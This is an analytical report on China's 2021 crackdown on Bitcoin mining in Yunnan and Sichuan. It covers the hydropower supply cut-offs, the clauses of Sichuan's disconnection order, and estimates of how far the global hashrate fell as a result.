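Authorities in Yunnan had acted against Bitcoin mines before 2021. In June 2020 they closed 64 mines on safety grounds after a fire at a hydropower station, ForkLog reports. That November, miners told Wu that the city of Baoshan had ordered power stations to stop supplying them from the 30th. Wu thought the order had more to do with money than with politics, and warned that Chinese energy companies often changed their attitude to mining. The wet season was over by then, so the stations had less surplus power to sell and many miners would have been leaving anyway. The network's estimated hashrate fell by 11% in a day, but that could easily have been chance.

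The 2021 notice quickly reached at least one station. On Monday 14 June, a miner told Forkast that his operations in Yunnan had closed because the hydropower station supplying them had received the notice. Since the order went to his electricity supplier, he had to stop mining whether or not an inspector visited.

Elsewhere it took much longer. In August the government of Yingjiang, a county on the border with Myanmar, ordered hydropower stations to stop supplying miners illegally and to dismantle the mining sites on their premises by the 24th. According to ForkLog, the stations had to report by the 25th that they had complied, or the county would remove the sites by force under police supervision. Protos' *China threatens to dismantle Bitcoin miners, power plants with force* adds that the reports were to go to the county's Development and Reform Bureau. It also says that officials would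 tear down the power stations themselves, but this looks like a misreading, since ForkLog mentions only the mining facilities.

The Yingjiang deadline came almost eight weeks after the province's inspections were supposed to end. Either the June inspections had missed some of the county's stations, or some stations had gone back to supplying mines.

### The 246 stations

In October, Yunnan's energy authority announced the result on the social network Weibo. By the end of September, it had identified 246 small and midsize hydropower stations supplying Bitcoin miners and had told the stations to stop, according to Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining*. The authority estimated this could save about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

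Spread over a year, 2 billion kilowatt-hours is a constant load of about 230 megawatts. At 20 trillion guesses per second for each kilowatt, that is enough for about 4.6 EH/s, or 2.7% of the network as it was before the April outage. The average station would have supplied a little over 0.9 megawatts, enough for about 580 machines like those at Bitmain's mine in Ordos. That mine drew as much power as 43 of these stations, so to stop the same amount of computing in Yunnan, officials had to deal with 43 owners, probably spread over many valleys.

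The figure also suggests that direct supply powered a large part of Yunnan's mining. According to ForkLog, the province had 8.72% of China's hashrate on the Cambridge mining map in April 2021. That is 4% of the world's hashrate and corresponds to about 340 megawatts. Averaged over a full year, supply from the 246 stations would account for two-thirds of that. But April is before the wet season, and small stations generate most of their electricity in summer. If they sold to miners for only half the year, the same 2 billion kilowatt-hours would be a load of about 460 megawatts in those months, more than all of Yunnan's mining in April. The true share depends on how many machines arrived for the summer of 2021, which nobody measured well.

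The announcement gave no dates for individual stations, so the count does not show how much mining had stopped by the end of June. It also covers stations that officials had found and told to stop. The authority said it had eliminated the illegal supply, but it could hardly have known about stations its inspectors had missed. Fortune (2022) reported that Chinese miners were still using off-grid electricity to avoid notice, when China had 21% of the world's mining according to Cambridge data. The Cambridge figures for Chinese provinces end in June 2021, so they do not show whether any of this later mining was in Yunnan.

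Cutting power to Bitcoin mines at small hydropower stations may not always have saved electricity. A station with a grid connection could sell the electricity to someone else, which would have helped a province short of power. If the station had no connection, the water would have flowed past the turbines without generating any.

George and colleagues estimate a far larger effect, with the ban reducing Yunnan's electricity use by 1,738 million kilowatt-hours a month. They compared monthly electricity use in the four main mining provinces with use in the rest of China, before and after May 2021. The estimated reduction equals a constant load of about 2,400 megawatts, ten times the figure for the 246 stations. It is also 28% of the entire Bitcoin network's power draw, although Yunnan had about 4% of the hashrate.

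Farms on authorised power and mines for other currencies could explain part of the gap, but surely not most of it. The method counts any change specific to Yunnan after May 2021 as an effect of the ban, and the province had a serious electricity shortage. *“十四五”云南电力短缺的影响、原因及对策*, a Chinese study of the shortage, describes three consecutive years of rationing and attributes it to both drought and the rapid growth of aluminium smelting. In September 2022 the government ordered smelters to cut output by 10%, which affected about 500,000 tonnes of annual capacity, according to Fastmarkets' *Yunnan aluminium producers ordered to cut output amid power rationing*. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 13,500 kilowatt-hours, so this order alone would save electricity more than three times as fast as closing off all 246 stations. George and colleagues' average for the four provinces held up when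 they controlled for the NDRC's warnings, but that check would not remove the effect of rationing in Yunnan alone.

### When the authorised mines stopped

There is little evidence about the mines that had proper power contracts. The best is a tweet from 30 June by Kevin Zhang, a vice-president at the American mining company Foundry, who wrote that all major Bitcoin mines in Yunnan had shut down by then. At least two sites had received orders to cut their power, according to Coinspeaker's *Chinese Crypto Miners Shut Operations in Yunnan in Anticipation of CCP Anniversary* (2021).

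Zhang connected the shutdown with the Communist Party's hundredth anniversary on 1 July. Coal mines and steelworks were reportedly closing for up to a week around that date to reduce smog and prevent accidents. Coinspeaker could not tell whether the Bitcoin mines' closure was also temporary. 30 June was also the last day of the Energy Bureau's inspection, so the orders could have been part of either the inspection or the anniversary closures. Zhang relied on an unnamed source and did not say which mines he counted as major.

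Advertisements for small hydropower stations are weaker evidence. Around the start of July, owners in Sichuan, Yunnan and Guangxi were putting their plants up for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace. Borak's *Hydropower plants go on sale in China amid mining crackdown* attributed the sales to the loss of demand from miners. On 5 July, Yicai Global instead blamed poor finances and environmental rules, though it accepted that the crackdown had cut off an important source of income. Both accounts suggest that many stations in the south-west had lost their mining customers by then, but these were mostly farms that took power directly from the stations.

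Yingjiang was still ordering stations to cut off miners in late August, so the zero that the Cambridge data show for China's hashrate in July and August cannot be literally true. A hashrate of zero would mean that the authorised mines in Yunnan had stopped as well. ForkLog mentions a notice against mining that State Grid sent to all provinces in July, but State Grid does not run the network in Yunnan.

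The first published rules that clearly applied to Yunnan's authorised mines were the national ones of September. If the shutdown on 30 June was only a pause for the anniversary, a mine that had passed its inspection could have kept buying power legally for most of the summer.

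## Sichuan orders the grid to disconnect 26 mining sites

On Friday 18 June 2021, Sichuan ordered its state-owned electricity companies to stop supplying Bitcoin mines and set 20 June as the deadline for closing 26 sites that State Grid had already identified. Sichuan could act faster than Yunnan because most of the 26 sites bought their electricity from the grid and were in industrial parks that the province had created for heavy users of power. Officials in Yunnan were still looking for the small hydropower stations that sold to miners.

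### The hydropower parks

Sichuan created the parks to use electricity that it would otherwise waste. About four-fifths of its hydropower comes from run-of-the-river stations, which have no reservoir to store summer water, and the province lacks the long-distance lines to sell the whole surplus elsewhere. Sixth Tone's *As China Pursues a Green Future, Bitcoin Miners Feel the Squeeze* reports that Sichuan failed to use more than 20 billion kilowatt-hours of hydropower in 2020, or 5.7% of production. That is about two-thirds of the 30.1 billion that Yicai Global reports for all of China.

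In 2019 the province chose six remote areas as "model zones" for industries that could absorb the surplus, the South China Morning Post reports. Local governments selected the companies, and their documents named blockchain as a key technology without mentioning mining. In May 2020 Sichuan's finance authority asked prefectures to withdraw from mining, but the winners that local governments announced a month later included several mines, according to TechNode. Ganzi prefecture had already accepted two mining projects, and Liangshan had attracted five "big data" projects that turned out to be mining farms.

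Mines in the parks paid a premium for a legal and supposedly stable supply. State Grid gained customers who might otherwise have bought directly from small power stations. Zhao Lei, who ran a local State Grid subsidiary, complained in May 2020 that such direct deals broke electricity market rules, evaded tax and were unsafe. In June, Sichuan's grid operator expected miners' electricity use to double within a year as farms moved into the parks, according to TechNode.

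For a while, officials treated the park mines as a success. Nine of the 26 sites later listed for shutdown had once been held up as model power consumers, according to Feng and Borak's *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China*. One owner of more than ten farms, whom Caixin calls Liu Weimin, was a frequent guest at government events, where officials praised businesses like his for lifting local people out of poverty. The province had promised to support the blockchain industry with surplus hydropower for three years, until the end of 2022.

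The supply was less stable than the premium implied. On 16 May 2021, State Grid in Aba prefecture told every business in the parks, not only the mines, to use less power because hot weather had raised demand before the summer rains arrived, according to The Block's *Bitcoin hash rate drops as Sichuan miners face short-term power cap* (2021). State Grid could therefore already restrict everyone in the parks with one instruction a month before the shutdown.

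### From a seminar to a shutdown notice

The National Energy Administration, the central government's energy regulator, told its Sichuan office to hold a seminar on 2 June with grid companies and electricity traders, according to a leaked document in Forkast's *Chinese province’s hydropower gives hope to crypto miners following crackdown elsewhere*. One topic was how much hydropower would be wasted if all the mines shut. The document did not propose a ban, and some miners took this as a good sign.

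The Block describes what appears to be the same meeting, but names the provincial Energy Bureau as the organiser. It says officials asked the state-owned power companies how many mines they supplied and how closing them would affect the local hydropower economy. The meeting ended without a policy decision, and no estimate of the cost became public. Miners had heard that they should prepare to leave by September, which would have let them operate for most of the wet season.

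A new state-run zone for mining and other digital businesses was due to open in the Sichuan city of Ya'an in June 2021. On Thursday 17 June, officials from the city's energy and technology bureaus met and decided to crack down on mining, and miners received a notice to shut down at 10 pm that night for "self-inspection". CoinDesk's *City in China's Sichuan Province Orders Crypto Miners to Shut Down* (2021) took these details from Chinese crypto news sites with anonymous sources and could not confirm them. One of the news sites said that all mines had to close before 25 June, including those in the hydropower parks.

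Bloomberg also reported a meeting in Ya'an that Thursday, but said the city had promised the province that it would root out Bitcoin and Ether mining within one year, a much longer timetable. Caixin repeats this account. The two versions are compatible if Ya'an meant to inspect its mines at once and close them for good later. On Friday, the province ordered the grid to disconnect 26 mining sites, which made the city's timetable moot.

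### The order, clause by clause

The Sichuan Development and Reform Commission and the Sichuan Energy Bureau issued the order jointly. They addressed it to city and prefecture governments, State Grid's Sichuan branch, the province-owned Sichuan Energy Investment Group, and other power companies owned by the central or provincial government. The order cited both Liu He's committee and a meeting of the provincial government. The table follows the English translation that CoinDesk published.

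| Clause | Who had to act | What they had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local governments, with help from State Grid and Sichuan Energy Investment Group | Screen and shut down the 26 companies that State Grid had reported | 20 June |
| 2 | Power companies owned by the central government or the province | Check their own customers and cut off any mine immediately | Report before 25 June |
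| 3 | Local governments | Search their areas, close any mine they found and approve no new ones | Report before 25 June |
| 4 | Local governments | Take responsibility for the closures and maintain social stability | None |

The 26 companies were in 15 counties across Aba, Ganzi, Ya'an, Panzhihua and Liangshan. Most had started operating between 2018 and 2021. They were formally only suspected of mining, and China Daily wrote that the province would shut them down if it confirmed the suspicion. Two days left little time for inspectors to visit mountain counties and hear objections, but State Grid had inspected the sites before it reported them.

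Accounts differ on who was supposed to close the 26 sites. In CoinDesk's translation, local governments were in charge and State Grid assisted. Ye and Feng wrote in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies* that State Grid's branch had to close them, and The Block describes an order to state-owned power companies to cut the supply. In practice the two roles were probably complementary, since a local government could declare a mine closed and State Grid could enforce the closure by disconnecting it.

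The first clause also required the Development and Reform Commission to track electricity use at the sites and report on it daily. This made compliance easy to check. A large mine's consumption falls to almost nothing when it stops, so officials in Chengdu, the provincial capital, could tell from meter readings whether a site hundreds of kilometres away had closed or later restarted.

The second clause seems to have been aimed mainly at state-owned power stations that supplied mines directly. CoinDesk's translation refers to electricity companies in general, but a summary of the Chinese text by the technology site Unikos Hardware (2021) refers specifically to companies that generate power, and China Daily also calls them power generation enterprises. The stations had to enforce the clause "without any discount", a Chinese idiom for carrying out an instruction in full. Mine owners who bought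 power from them had no say in when it was cut off, unlike owners in Inner Mongolia, who were expected to close their own mines.

The province did not address the order to any private power stations, though many of the small stations that sold to miners were privately owned. It could reach those stations only through the third clause, which told local governments to search their whole territory. The same clause banned the approval of new projects, which ended the parks' use for mining.

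The fourth clause put the responsibility on local governments, which had to show political awareness and keep the peace while closing businesses they had recruited. The order did not specify what kind of unrest they might face. Mines employed few people permanently, but some had raised money from the public by promising high returns, and owners of machines could lose large sums at short notice.

Copies of the order circulated on social media without an official announcement. On the Friday it came out, the provincial energy bureau told Caixin that it was still checking whether the documents were genuine. Readers had reason to be careful after the confusion over Yunnan's notice a week earlier. But CoinDesk, The Block and the South China Morning Post each verified the order, and industry sources told Caixin that it was real. State media were reporting its terms by Sunday. The bureau had co-signed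 the order, so its reply may have come from an official who had not yet seen it or was not allowed to discuss it.

### How State Grid found the 26 sites

No published account explains exactly how State Grid drew up the list, but it knew each customer's name, address and electricity consumption, which it could use to recognise mines. Most of the mines had "technology" or "big data" in their names, such as Heishui Kedi Big Data Tech. Those names would not have helped much in a city, but in a remote mountain county, a technology company that used as much power as a large factory was conspicuous, especially if its consumption rose every May and fell every autumn.

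Most of the sites on the list had also applied for a place in a park, so State Grid and the local government had dealt with them before they were connected. The Block suggests that this registration may be why they were the first to lose power. The early June meeting may also have helped, because power companies had to count the mines they supplied to estimate the cost of closing them, and that count could serve as a list of sites to disconnect.

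Sichuan issued its list 16 days after that meeting, whereas officials in Inner Mongolia had needed about nine months to identify 21 farms. Sichuan was faster partly because most of the companies it began with had come forward, while Inner Mongolia was looking for companies that had hidden what they did.

One farm on the list, which Caixin visited in Heishui county, had 80,000 machines. If each drew 1,600 watts, like the machines at Bitmain's mine in Ordos, the farm needed about 128 megawatts. Disconnecting it would then have removed as much load as cutting miners off from about 140 of the hydropower stations that Yunnan caught supplying them, which provided less than one megawatt each on average.

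It is unclear how much of Sichuan's mining took place at the 26 sites. Industry insiders told Caixin that Liu's farms, all of which had to close, used an eighth of the electricity consumed by the province's Bitcoin mines. Liu said the farms could produce 70 to 80 bitcoins a day in peak season. If both figures described the summer of 2020, when the network issued about 900 bitcoins a day, Sichuan would have had about two-thirds of the world's hashrate, far more than the Cambridge mining map shows. One of the figures must be wrong, or Liu was describing the period before May 2020, when the network issued twice as many bitcoins a day.

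### The night of 19 June

The Heishui farm stopped at 9 pm on Saturday 19 June. The official deadline for finishing the work was *qian* ("before") 20 June, which in Chinese can include or exclude the 20th. If it included the 20th, the farm stopped more than a day early. The Saturday shutdown fits the stricter reading, which gave the mines little more than a day to comply.

Caixin describes the farm's 2,000 cooling fans stopping one after another as its manager, whom it calls Ye Lang, ended operations. This suggests that staff switched off the site in stages, since everything would have lost power at once if State Grid had opened a breaker. The manager knew that the grid company would disconnect him if he did nothing, so the order could work without anyone cutting the supply line.

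Photographs from Caixin (2021) show employees of a mining company in the same prefecture gathering at a restaurant on the evening of the shutdown. They also show a guard burning leftover packaging the next day and villagers loading the machines onto a truck on 21 June.

Reports about the rest of the province agree on the timing of the shutdown but not on its extent. China Daily wrote that Sichuan's mines lost power in the early hours of Sunday. Unikos Hardware, citing Chinese media, said that the authorities cut off every mine in the province at once. On Sunday afternoon, Global Times' *China to shut down over 90% of its Bitcoin mining capacity* (2021) said only that "many" mines had closed. The Global Times account is more believable, because local governments had until the following Friday to report on mines outside the list and may not have found them all by Sunday. Mining pools with Chinese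 customers were already losing hashrate on Saturday.

Officials also checked some sites in person. A former miner told AFP, in a report carried by Hong Kong Free Press, that working groups had come to make sure his operation had shut down and removed its machines. Removing the machines made the closure harder to reverse than cutting the power alone. In parts of Sichuan, officials told miners to clear out their computers and demolish the buildings overnight, according to The Economist's *There was gold in them thar hills* (2021).

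### Mines that were not on the list

Little is known about what the wider search found. Sichuan asked for results before 25 June but does not seem to have published a count, whereas Yunnan later announced that it had caught 246 stations. The Block warned at the time that the order might be less effective against mines on direct supply, and its article *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* described a significant number of small sites that neither the government nor State Grid could see.

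Some of these mines kept running. In early July, a miner told The Economist that he was still buying power from a privately owned hydropower station whose owner did not want to lose the income. The station risked being fined or disconnected by the grid company. During the interview, the miner agreed to buy another farm for 5 million yuan. Its power station had no grid connection, so State Grid could not threaten it with either penalty.

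He expected to earn the money back in 15 days. In early July a typical machine earned about 1.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so he would have needed machines drawing about 9 megawatts, ignoring the cost of electricity. That is a plausible size for a farm beside a small hydropower station. Earning the money back that quickly could justify the purchase even if he expected inspectors to find the farm within a month or two.

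Sichuan's water department said that 1,360 of the 5,131 small hydropower stations on its list for environmental "rectification" had suspended operations as of 30 June. Forkast's *Sichuan shuts 1,360 hydropower stations for suspected crypto-related checks* linked the suspensions to the crackdown on mining, but the department did not. According to Yicai Global, regulators had told a fifth of the province's small stations, or about 1,000, to shut in 2020 because of missing approvals and environmental damage. Most of the suspensions therefore probably came from this earlier clean-up. Some of the stations may have supplied miners, in which case the clean-up would have closed mines as a side effect.

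Electricity statistics do not settle the matter either. George and colleagues found that electricity use fell after May 2021 in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Yunnan, but not in Sichuan. They suggest that miners in Sichuan may have kept operating secretly with power from the province's many small dams, or that the government enforced the ban less strictly at first. Growth in other demand could also have hidden the closures. Or the official consumption figures may never have included mines on direct supply, in which case closing them would not have changed the data.

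The most widely repeated estimate was that more than 90% of China's Bitcoin mining had shut. It came from Shentu Qingchun, the head of a blockchain company in Shenzhen, who told Global Times that this much capacity would be suspended in the short term now that Sichuan had joined the other main mining regions in acting against mining. His estimate covered all the regions together and depended on the mines obeying. Hong Kong Free Press reported it as the result of the closures in Sichuan alone.

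### What the shutdown cost

The order came at the start of the months when the parks were most useful. The Cambridge figures give a rough upper limit for the electricity the mines would otherwise have bought. If Sichuan had hosted 61% of Chinese mining, as it did at the height of the 2020 season, its mines would have drawn about 2,400 megawatts. From 20 June to the end of October, that comes to 7.6 billion kilowatt-hours, more than a third of the electricity the province had left unused in all of 2020.

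Unikos Hardware gives a much higher figure for mining in Sichuan, 8 million kilowatts (8,000 megawatts). That is almost as much as the Bitcoin network drew worldwide, so it can hardly be right, even if many machines in the province mined other currencies.

Less than 7.6 billion kilowatt-hours was wasted if other customers bought some of the electricity, and Barrett argued in *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off* (2021) that they would. Demand for hydropower was rising across the country, drought had reduced supply, and a Morgan Stanley report that June listed Sichuan among the provinces short of power. David Fishman, an energy consultant, told Barrett that welcoming miners might have made sense a few years earlier, when there was too much electricity, but that there was now potentially too little. Barrett also noted that a power line from the Xiangjiaba dam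 to Shanghai had spare capacity.

This is a good argument for large dams with access to such lines. It is weaker for the mountain counties where the parks were, because a station that cannot get its electricity out of the valley cannot supply Shanghai during a power shortage. Sichuan's own shortage that May also came before the heavy rains, so the province could be short of power in spring and still have too much in July.

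Later data don't help measure the waste. George and colleagues found that Sichuan generated more hydropower and sent more electricity to other provinces after the ban, but two very large new dams, Baihetan and Wudongde, added so much capacity in the area that these totals could have risen despite a loss at small stations.

How much the owners of those stations lost depended on whether they had another customer. Zhang Huifu, who owned a 9-megawatt station in Sichuan, told Yicai Global that miners paid 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour and the grid paid 0.26. He earned a little over a million yuan a year from selling to both. Selling 17 million kilowatt-hours to the grid instead of to miners would cost him about a million yuan. His station could generate more than twice that much electricity in six months at full power. An owner who could not sell to the grid lost the full 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

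Mining companies lost the most profitable part of their year. Caixin reports that the Heishui farm expected to earn more than 90 million yuan in the six months of high water. That is only 0.16 yuan per kilowatt-hour for a site of about 128 megawatts, so the figure was probably the farm's income from hosting other people's machines. The bitcoins mined there would have been worth roughly eight times as much at mid-June prices, and most of that would have gone to the machines' owners. Liu told Caixin that a new farm generally paid for itself within a year, so those built for the 2021 season probably never did.

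Many of the machines had only just arrived. A reporter for Caixin's *Reporter’s Notebook* (2021) had travelled with a convoy that took a week to bring machines from Xinjiang to Aba. On 2 May, villagers paid 100 to 200 yuan a day unloaded them and carried them into the farms in baskets on their backs. Those machines had run for at most seven weeks before the order came. They could have run for at least ten more if the province had kept to the September date that miners had heard about.

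Moving the machines abroad was slow and expensive. Kirk Su, a miner who also ran a logistics business, chartered Boeing 747s to carry used machines out of China, mostly to Russia and Kazakhstan. He told The Economist that building a mining farm in America cost five to ten times as much as in China, and that more than half of Chinese miners' computers would stay in the country for now. He had stacked 10,000 of his own machines to the ceiling of an abandoned school in southern Sichuan, and he estimated that he was losing a million yuan a day in potential profit from them.

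## How fast and how far the global hashrate fell

Bitcoin's hashrate fell by about half in seven weeks, from 180 EH/s in mid-May 2021 to about 85 EH/s at the start of July. It fell by roughly 30 EH/s in May, before any of the June orders, by another 23 EH/s after the orders in Xinjiang and Qinghai, and by about 42 EH/s after the order in Sichuan. Orders to shut mines down or cut their power probably explain 60% to 80% of the total fall.

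### Seven weeks of falling hashrate

The difficulty resets every 2,016 blocks, and multiplying the new difficulty by 2^32 / 600 gives a fairly exact average hashrate over those blocks. The difficulty peaked at 25.05 trillion in mid-May, so the network had averaged 179 EH/s over the previous two weeks. It then fell at four resets in a row, for the first time since 2011, CoinDesk reported in July. The table gives averages calculated from the difficulties in that article, in CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Records Largest Drop in History, Price Jumps* and in ForkLog.

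| Period | Difficulty (trillions) | Cut at the end | Average block time (minutes) | Average hashrate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–29 May | 25.05 | 16% | 11.9 | 151 |
| 29 May–13 June | 21.05 | 5% | 10.6 | 143 |
| 13 June–3 July | 19.93 | 28% | 13.9 | 103 |
| 3–18 July | 14.36 | 5% | 10.5 | 98 |

The 28% difficulty cut on 3 July was still the largest in Bitcoin's history as of May 2026, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Difficulty Adjustment History*. It understates how far the hashrate had fallen by then, because the average of 103 EH/s includes several days before Sichuan's order.

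Seven-day averages of the hashrate cover the dates between difficulty resets. Copeland's *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%* gives these averages for the start and end of the worst period, and K33's *23-minute blocks* (2021) gives them for the week after Sichuan's order. Hashrate Index (2021), a mining data service, recorded the return to 100 EH/s.

| Date | Seven-day average (EH/s) | Source |
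|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | 181 | CoinDesk |
| 9 June | 150 | The Block |
| 13 June | 136 | Copeland |
| 15 June | 129 | CoinDesk |
| 18 June | 127 | The Block |
| About 21 June | 116 | K33 |
| 27 June | 91 | K33 |
| 3 July | 85 | Copeland |
| 17 July | 100 | Hashrate Index |

Block times confirm the low of 85 EH/s. At a difficulty of 19.93 trillion, that hashrate would produce a block every 16.8 minutes, while ten-minute blocks would require 143 EH/s. Tahiri (2021), in *BTC On-Chain Analysis*, reports from Glassnode's data that the seven-day average block time peaked at 1,033 seconds (17.2 minutes) on 2 July, which implies 83 EH/s. An estimate based only on that day's difficulty, which assumes ten-minute blocks, would have been about 70% too high.

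Some accounts give a much deeper low. Spark describes a 66% decline, to about 61 EH/s, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the bottom at 57.47 EH/s on 27 June. These are single-day figures. At the difficulty of the time, 58 blocks in 24 hours would imply exactly 57.47 EH/s. Glassnode's *The Week On-chain (Week 27, 2021)* (2021) counts 58 blocks but dates them to 28 June. It also gives 65 EH/s and an average block time of 1,958 seconds for the same low. Those figures would require about 66 and 44 blocks respectively, so they can't all describe the same 24 hours.

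A network running at 85 EH/s should find about 86 blocks a day, give or take nine. Bad luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain a day with only 58, and some machines may have been off only briefly. But 58 blocks could also come from a true hashrate of up to about 75 EH/s, so the seven-day low of about 85 EH/s is the safer measure of the fall.

### Dating the cuts with pool data

Hashrate estimates became less precise as the network shrank, because fewer blocks arrived. *Correcting the error in getnetworkhashrateps* derives a typical random error of about 1/√b for an estimate based on b blocks. The error is usually 8% for a one-day estimate and 3% for a weekly one. At 16.8 minutes per block, a day has 86 blocks and a week has 600, which raises the errors to 11% and 4%.

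In *Hunting the Real Bitcoin Network Hashrate*, Lopp checked such estimates against the hashrate that mining pools reported in 2022 and 2023. One-day estimates were off by 6.7% on average and seven-day estimates by 3.8%. Chance alone would produce average errors of about 6.7% and 2.5% (an average error is about four-fifths of the typical error used above). The seven-day error was larger than chance would produce partly because seven-day estimates lag behind a changing network. This lag matters even more during a sudden shutdown.

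Pools can see a cut much sooner. A pool's customers submit shares, which are near misses that meet a far easier target than a valid block must. A pool with 20 EH/s would have found only about 20 blocks a day in late June, but it receives shares constantly. With a million shares in an hour, the random error in its hashrate estimate would be 0.1%. However, outsiders can't verify what a pool publishes, as Lopp points out, and a pool's hashrate can also fall because customers switch pools without turning anything off.

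The hashrate of several Chinese pools had dropped sharply by the evening of 9 June, the day of the Zhundong deadline. Over the next 24 hours, AntPool lost 12% of its hashrate and Poolin 4%, according to Forkast. 1THash, a smaller pool, lost about 70% that week, CoinDesk reported. Its owner was based in Sichuan, a province that had not yet ordered any closures, so customers leaving the pool or moving their machines may explain part of the loss.

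The readings after Sichuan's order are clearer. The Block reported that at 12:15 UTC on Saturday 19 June, the hashrates of AntPool, BTC.com and Poolin were 10% to 22% lower than the day before. F2Pool and ViaBTC had lost less than 5%, and 1THash had lost another 46%. It was 8:15 pm in Sichuan, 45 minutes before the 80,000-machine farm in Heishui shut down, so other large sites must have stopped earlier that day. On Sunday afternoon, Global Times cited 24-hour falls of 20% to 40% at Huobi Pool, Binance and AntPool.

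The pool data therefore indicate that much of the Sichuan shutdown happened on the weekend of the deadline. Block data from that Saturday are weak evidence at best. They give a one-day estimate of 111 EH/s for the network's hashrate, 13% below the weekly average of 127 EH/s, but a gap that large occurs fairly often by chance.

### How much hashrate each June order removed

Weekly averages measure the size of the fall better than pool data because they cover the whole network. Between 9 and 18 June the average fell from 150 to 127 EH/s, a loss of 23 EH/s, give or take about 6. ForkLog reports an average block time of 12 minutes on 11 June, which corresponds to a hashrate of 126 EH/s and suggests that most of the loss came within two days of the Xinjiang order.

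The Block relayed a report that mines drawing 1.9 gigawatts in Xinjiang had shut down. At the usual 20 trillion hashes per second for each kilowatt, those mines would have produced 38 EH/s, well above what the network lost. The 1.9 gigawatts may have been the sites' full capacity, and some of their machines may already have been moved to Sichuan. Many of the machines may also have been older models, which computed about half as many hashes for the same power.

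The fall after Sichuan's order was larger. CoinDesk wrote that the hashrate stabilised on 29 June after falling for ten straight days, so the decline began around 18 June, the day of the order. The weekly average fell from 127 EH/s to 91 by 27 June and 85 by 3 July. This drop of 42 EH/s was a third of the network that had remained before the order. It corresponds to about 2,100 megawatts, close to the 2,400 megawatts that Sichuan's mines might have drawn at the height of the season. The last 6 EH/s of the drop could be due to chance or could include the mines in Yunnan that reportedly closed around 30 June.

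### What happened in May

The network had already lost about 30 EH/s before 9 June, and the timing makes it hard to blame the national crackdown for most of this loss. If the hashrate had fallen steadily from 180 EH/s after 13 May, an average of 151 EH/s for the period would put it near 122 EH/s at the end of the month. But according to The Block, the weekly average was 150 EH/s on 9 June, only slightly higher than on 29 May. Most of the fall must therefore have come early in the period, probably in the week before Liu He's committee met on 21 May.

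Electricity shortages in Yunnan and in Sichuan's hydropower parks that month may explain part of the fall in hashrate. The limits on power use also affected miners, but they were responses to hot weather and drought.

The falling price of bitcoin is a weaker explanation for the drop in hashrate, although Glassnode's *The Week On-chain (Week 26, 2021)* (2021) found that miners' total revenue had dropped 65.5% from its March and April level. Even at the peak difficulty and the early July price of about $34,700, a typical machine would have earned 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and an older one about 0.45 yuan. Mines in Inner Mongolia had paid less than 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2020, so owners would have lost money by turning the machines off. Glassnode also says that a chip shortage had kept new competitors out and left even outdated machines profitable.

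Inner Mongolia's closures probably contributed too. The region had perhaps 8% or 9% of the network, or about 15 EH/s, but many of its machines had left before May. Some were already running elsewhere, and others were on trucks to Sichuan for the wet season. Sam Doctor of the financial services firm BitOoda also blamed Iran for a little of the overall decline, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Hashrate Stabilizes After China Crackdown* (2021). By Rauchs's figures, Iran's hashrate fell from about 7 EH/s in April, or 4.6% of the network, to 3.75 EH/s in August, so it can account for only 3 or 4 EH/s. There is no good way to divide the 30 EH/s among these causes.

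### The share due to the orders

The global hashrate fell by about 95 EH/s in total, from 180 to 85. Of this, 65 EH/s disappeared after 9 June. Some of that would have been lost even without the orders, because of Iran, the seasonal move and ordinary closures. Subtracting a generous 10 EH/s for these gives a cautious estimate of 55 EH/s lost because of the orders.

The upper limit is all of China's mining. The blogger DSHR (2021) noted in *The Great Mining Migration* that Cambridge figures for May put this at 70.9 EH/s, or 44% of the world total. At the mid-May peak, 44% would be 79 EH/s. This would count every Chinese machine that government orders shut down in May, including those in Inner Mongolia.

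The orders therefore account for between 55 and 79 of the 95 EH/s (58% to 83%), and took between 30% and 44% of the world's Bitcoin mining offline. The range includes both farms that a grid company or power station disconnected and farms whose owners switched off because they had been told to, as the two can't be distinguished in hashrate data.

*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* uses a higher figure, 51.1%, for Bitcoin's exposure to the ban. Ju and colleagues counted the whole decline from the peak around 15 May to the low as an effect of China's policy. That is reasonable for comparing how Bitcoin and Ethereum recovered, but it includes the effects of the May power shortages and of everything that happened outside China. The same method gives an exposure of 25.8% for Ethereum. The local orders affected Ethereum miners too, by closing farms that housed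 their machines, according to The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas* (2021).

### Whether all of China's mines shut down

Several people in the industry said that nearly all Chinese mining had stopped. *Graphing China's Cryptocurrency Crackdown* (DSHR, 2021) quotes a CNBC interview in which Darin Feinstein, a founder of the American mining companies Blockcap and Core Scientific, described "a complete shutdown of mining in a targeted geographic region" that affected more than half the network. That share is too high because it includes the entire fall in hashrate, not only the part that occurred in China.

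A nearly complete shutdown is more plausible, at least for a short time. On the Cambridge figures, the network averaged about 161 EH/s in May, with about 90 EH/s of it outside China. In early July the entire network had only 85 EH/s. China could have contributed very little of that unless mining had also shrunk a lot elsewhere, and American mining grew from 15.7 EH/s in January to 26.2 EH/s in June.

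This calculation depends on the Cambridge mining map, which may have put China's share too low. If China had 55% of the network in May, the rest of the world would have had about 72 EH/s, and China could still have had 13 EH/s in early July. Even so, about 85% of its mining would have stopped.

Shentu Qingchun forecast in Global Times that "more than 90 percent" of Chinese mining would shut, which he equated with a third of the world's hashrate. The network did lose a third of its hashrate between 18 June and 3 July, so his forecast is plausible for early July. Nobody can confirm the exact percentage from block data, because a tenth of Chinese mining was only about 7 EH/s, twice the typical error of a weekly estimate at the time.

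Fortune (2021) reported industry analysts' estimate that over 70% of China's capacity went offline in one week in June. The global hashrate fell by 36 EH/s between 18 and 27 June, which was about half of China's capacity in May and about three-quarters of what remained after the losses that followed the Xinjiang order. The estimate therefore holds only if the analysts meant 70% of the capacity still running in mid-June.

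Rauchs (2021) found in *Geographic shift* that the global hashrate dropped by 38% in June. Because this was close to China's earlier share, he suggested that Chinese miners had stopped at the same time. The weekly figures instead show separate drops after 9 June and after 18 June, with several nearly flat days in between.

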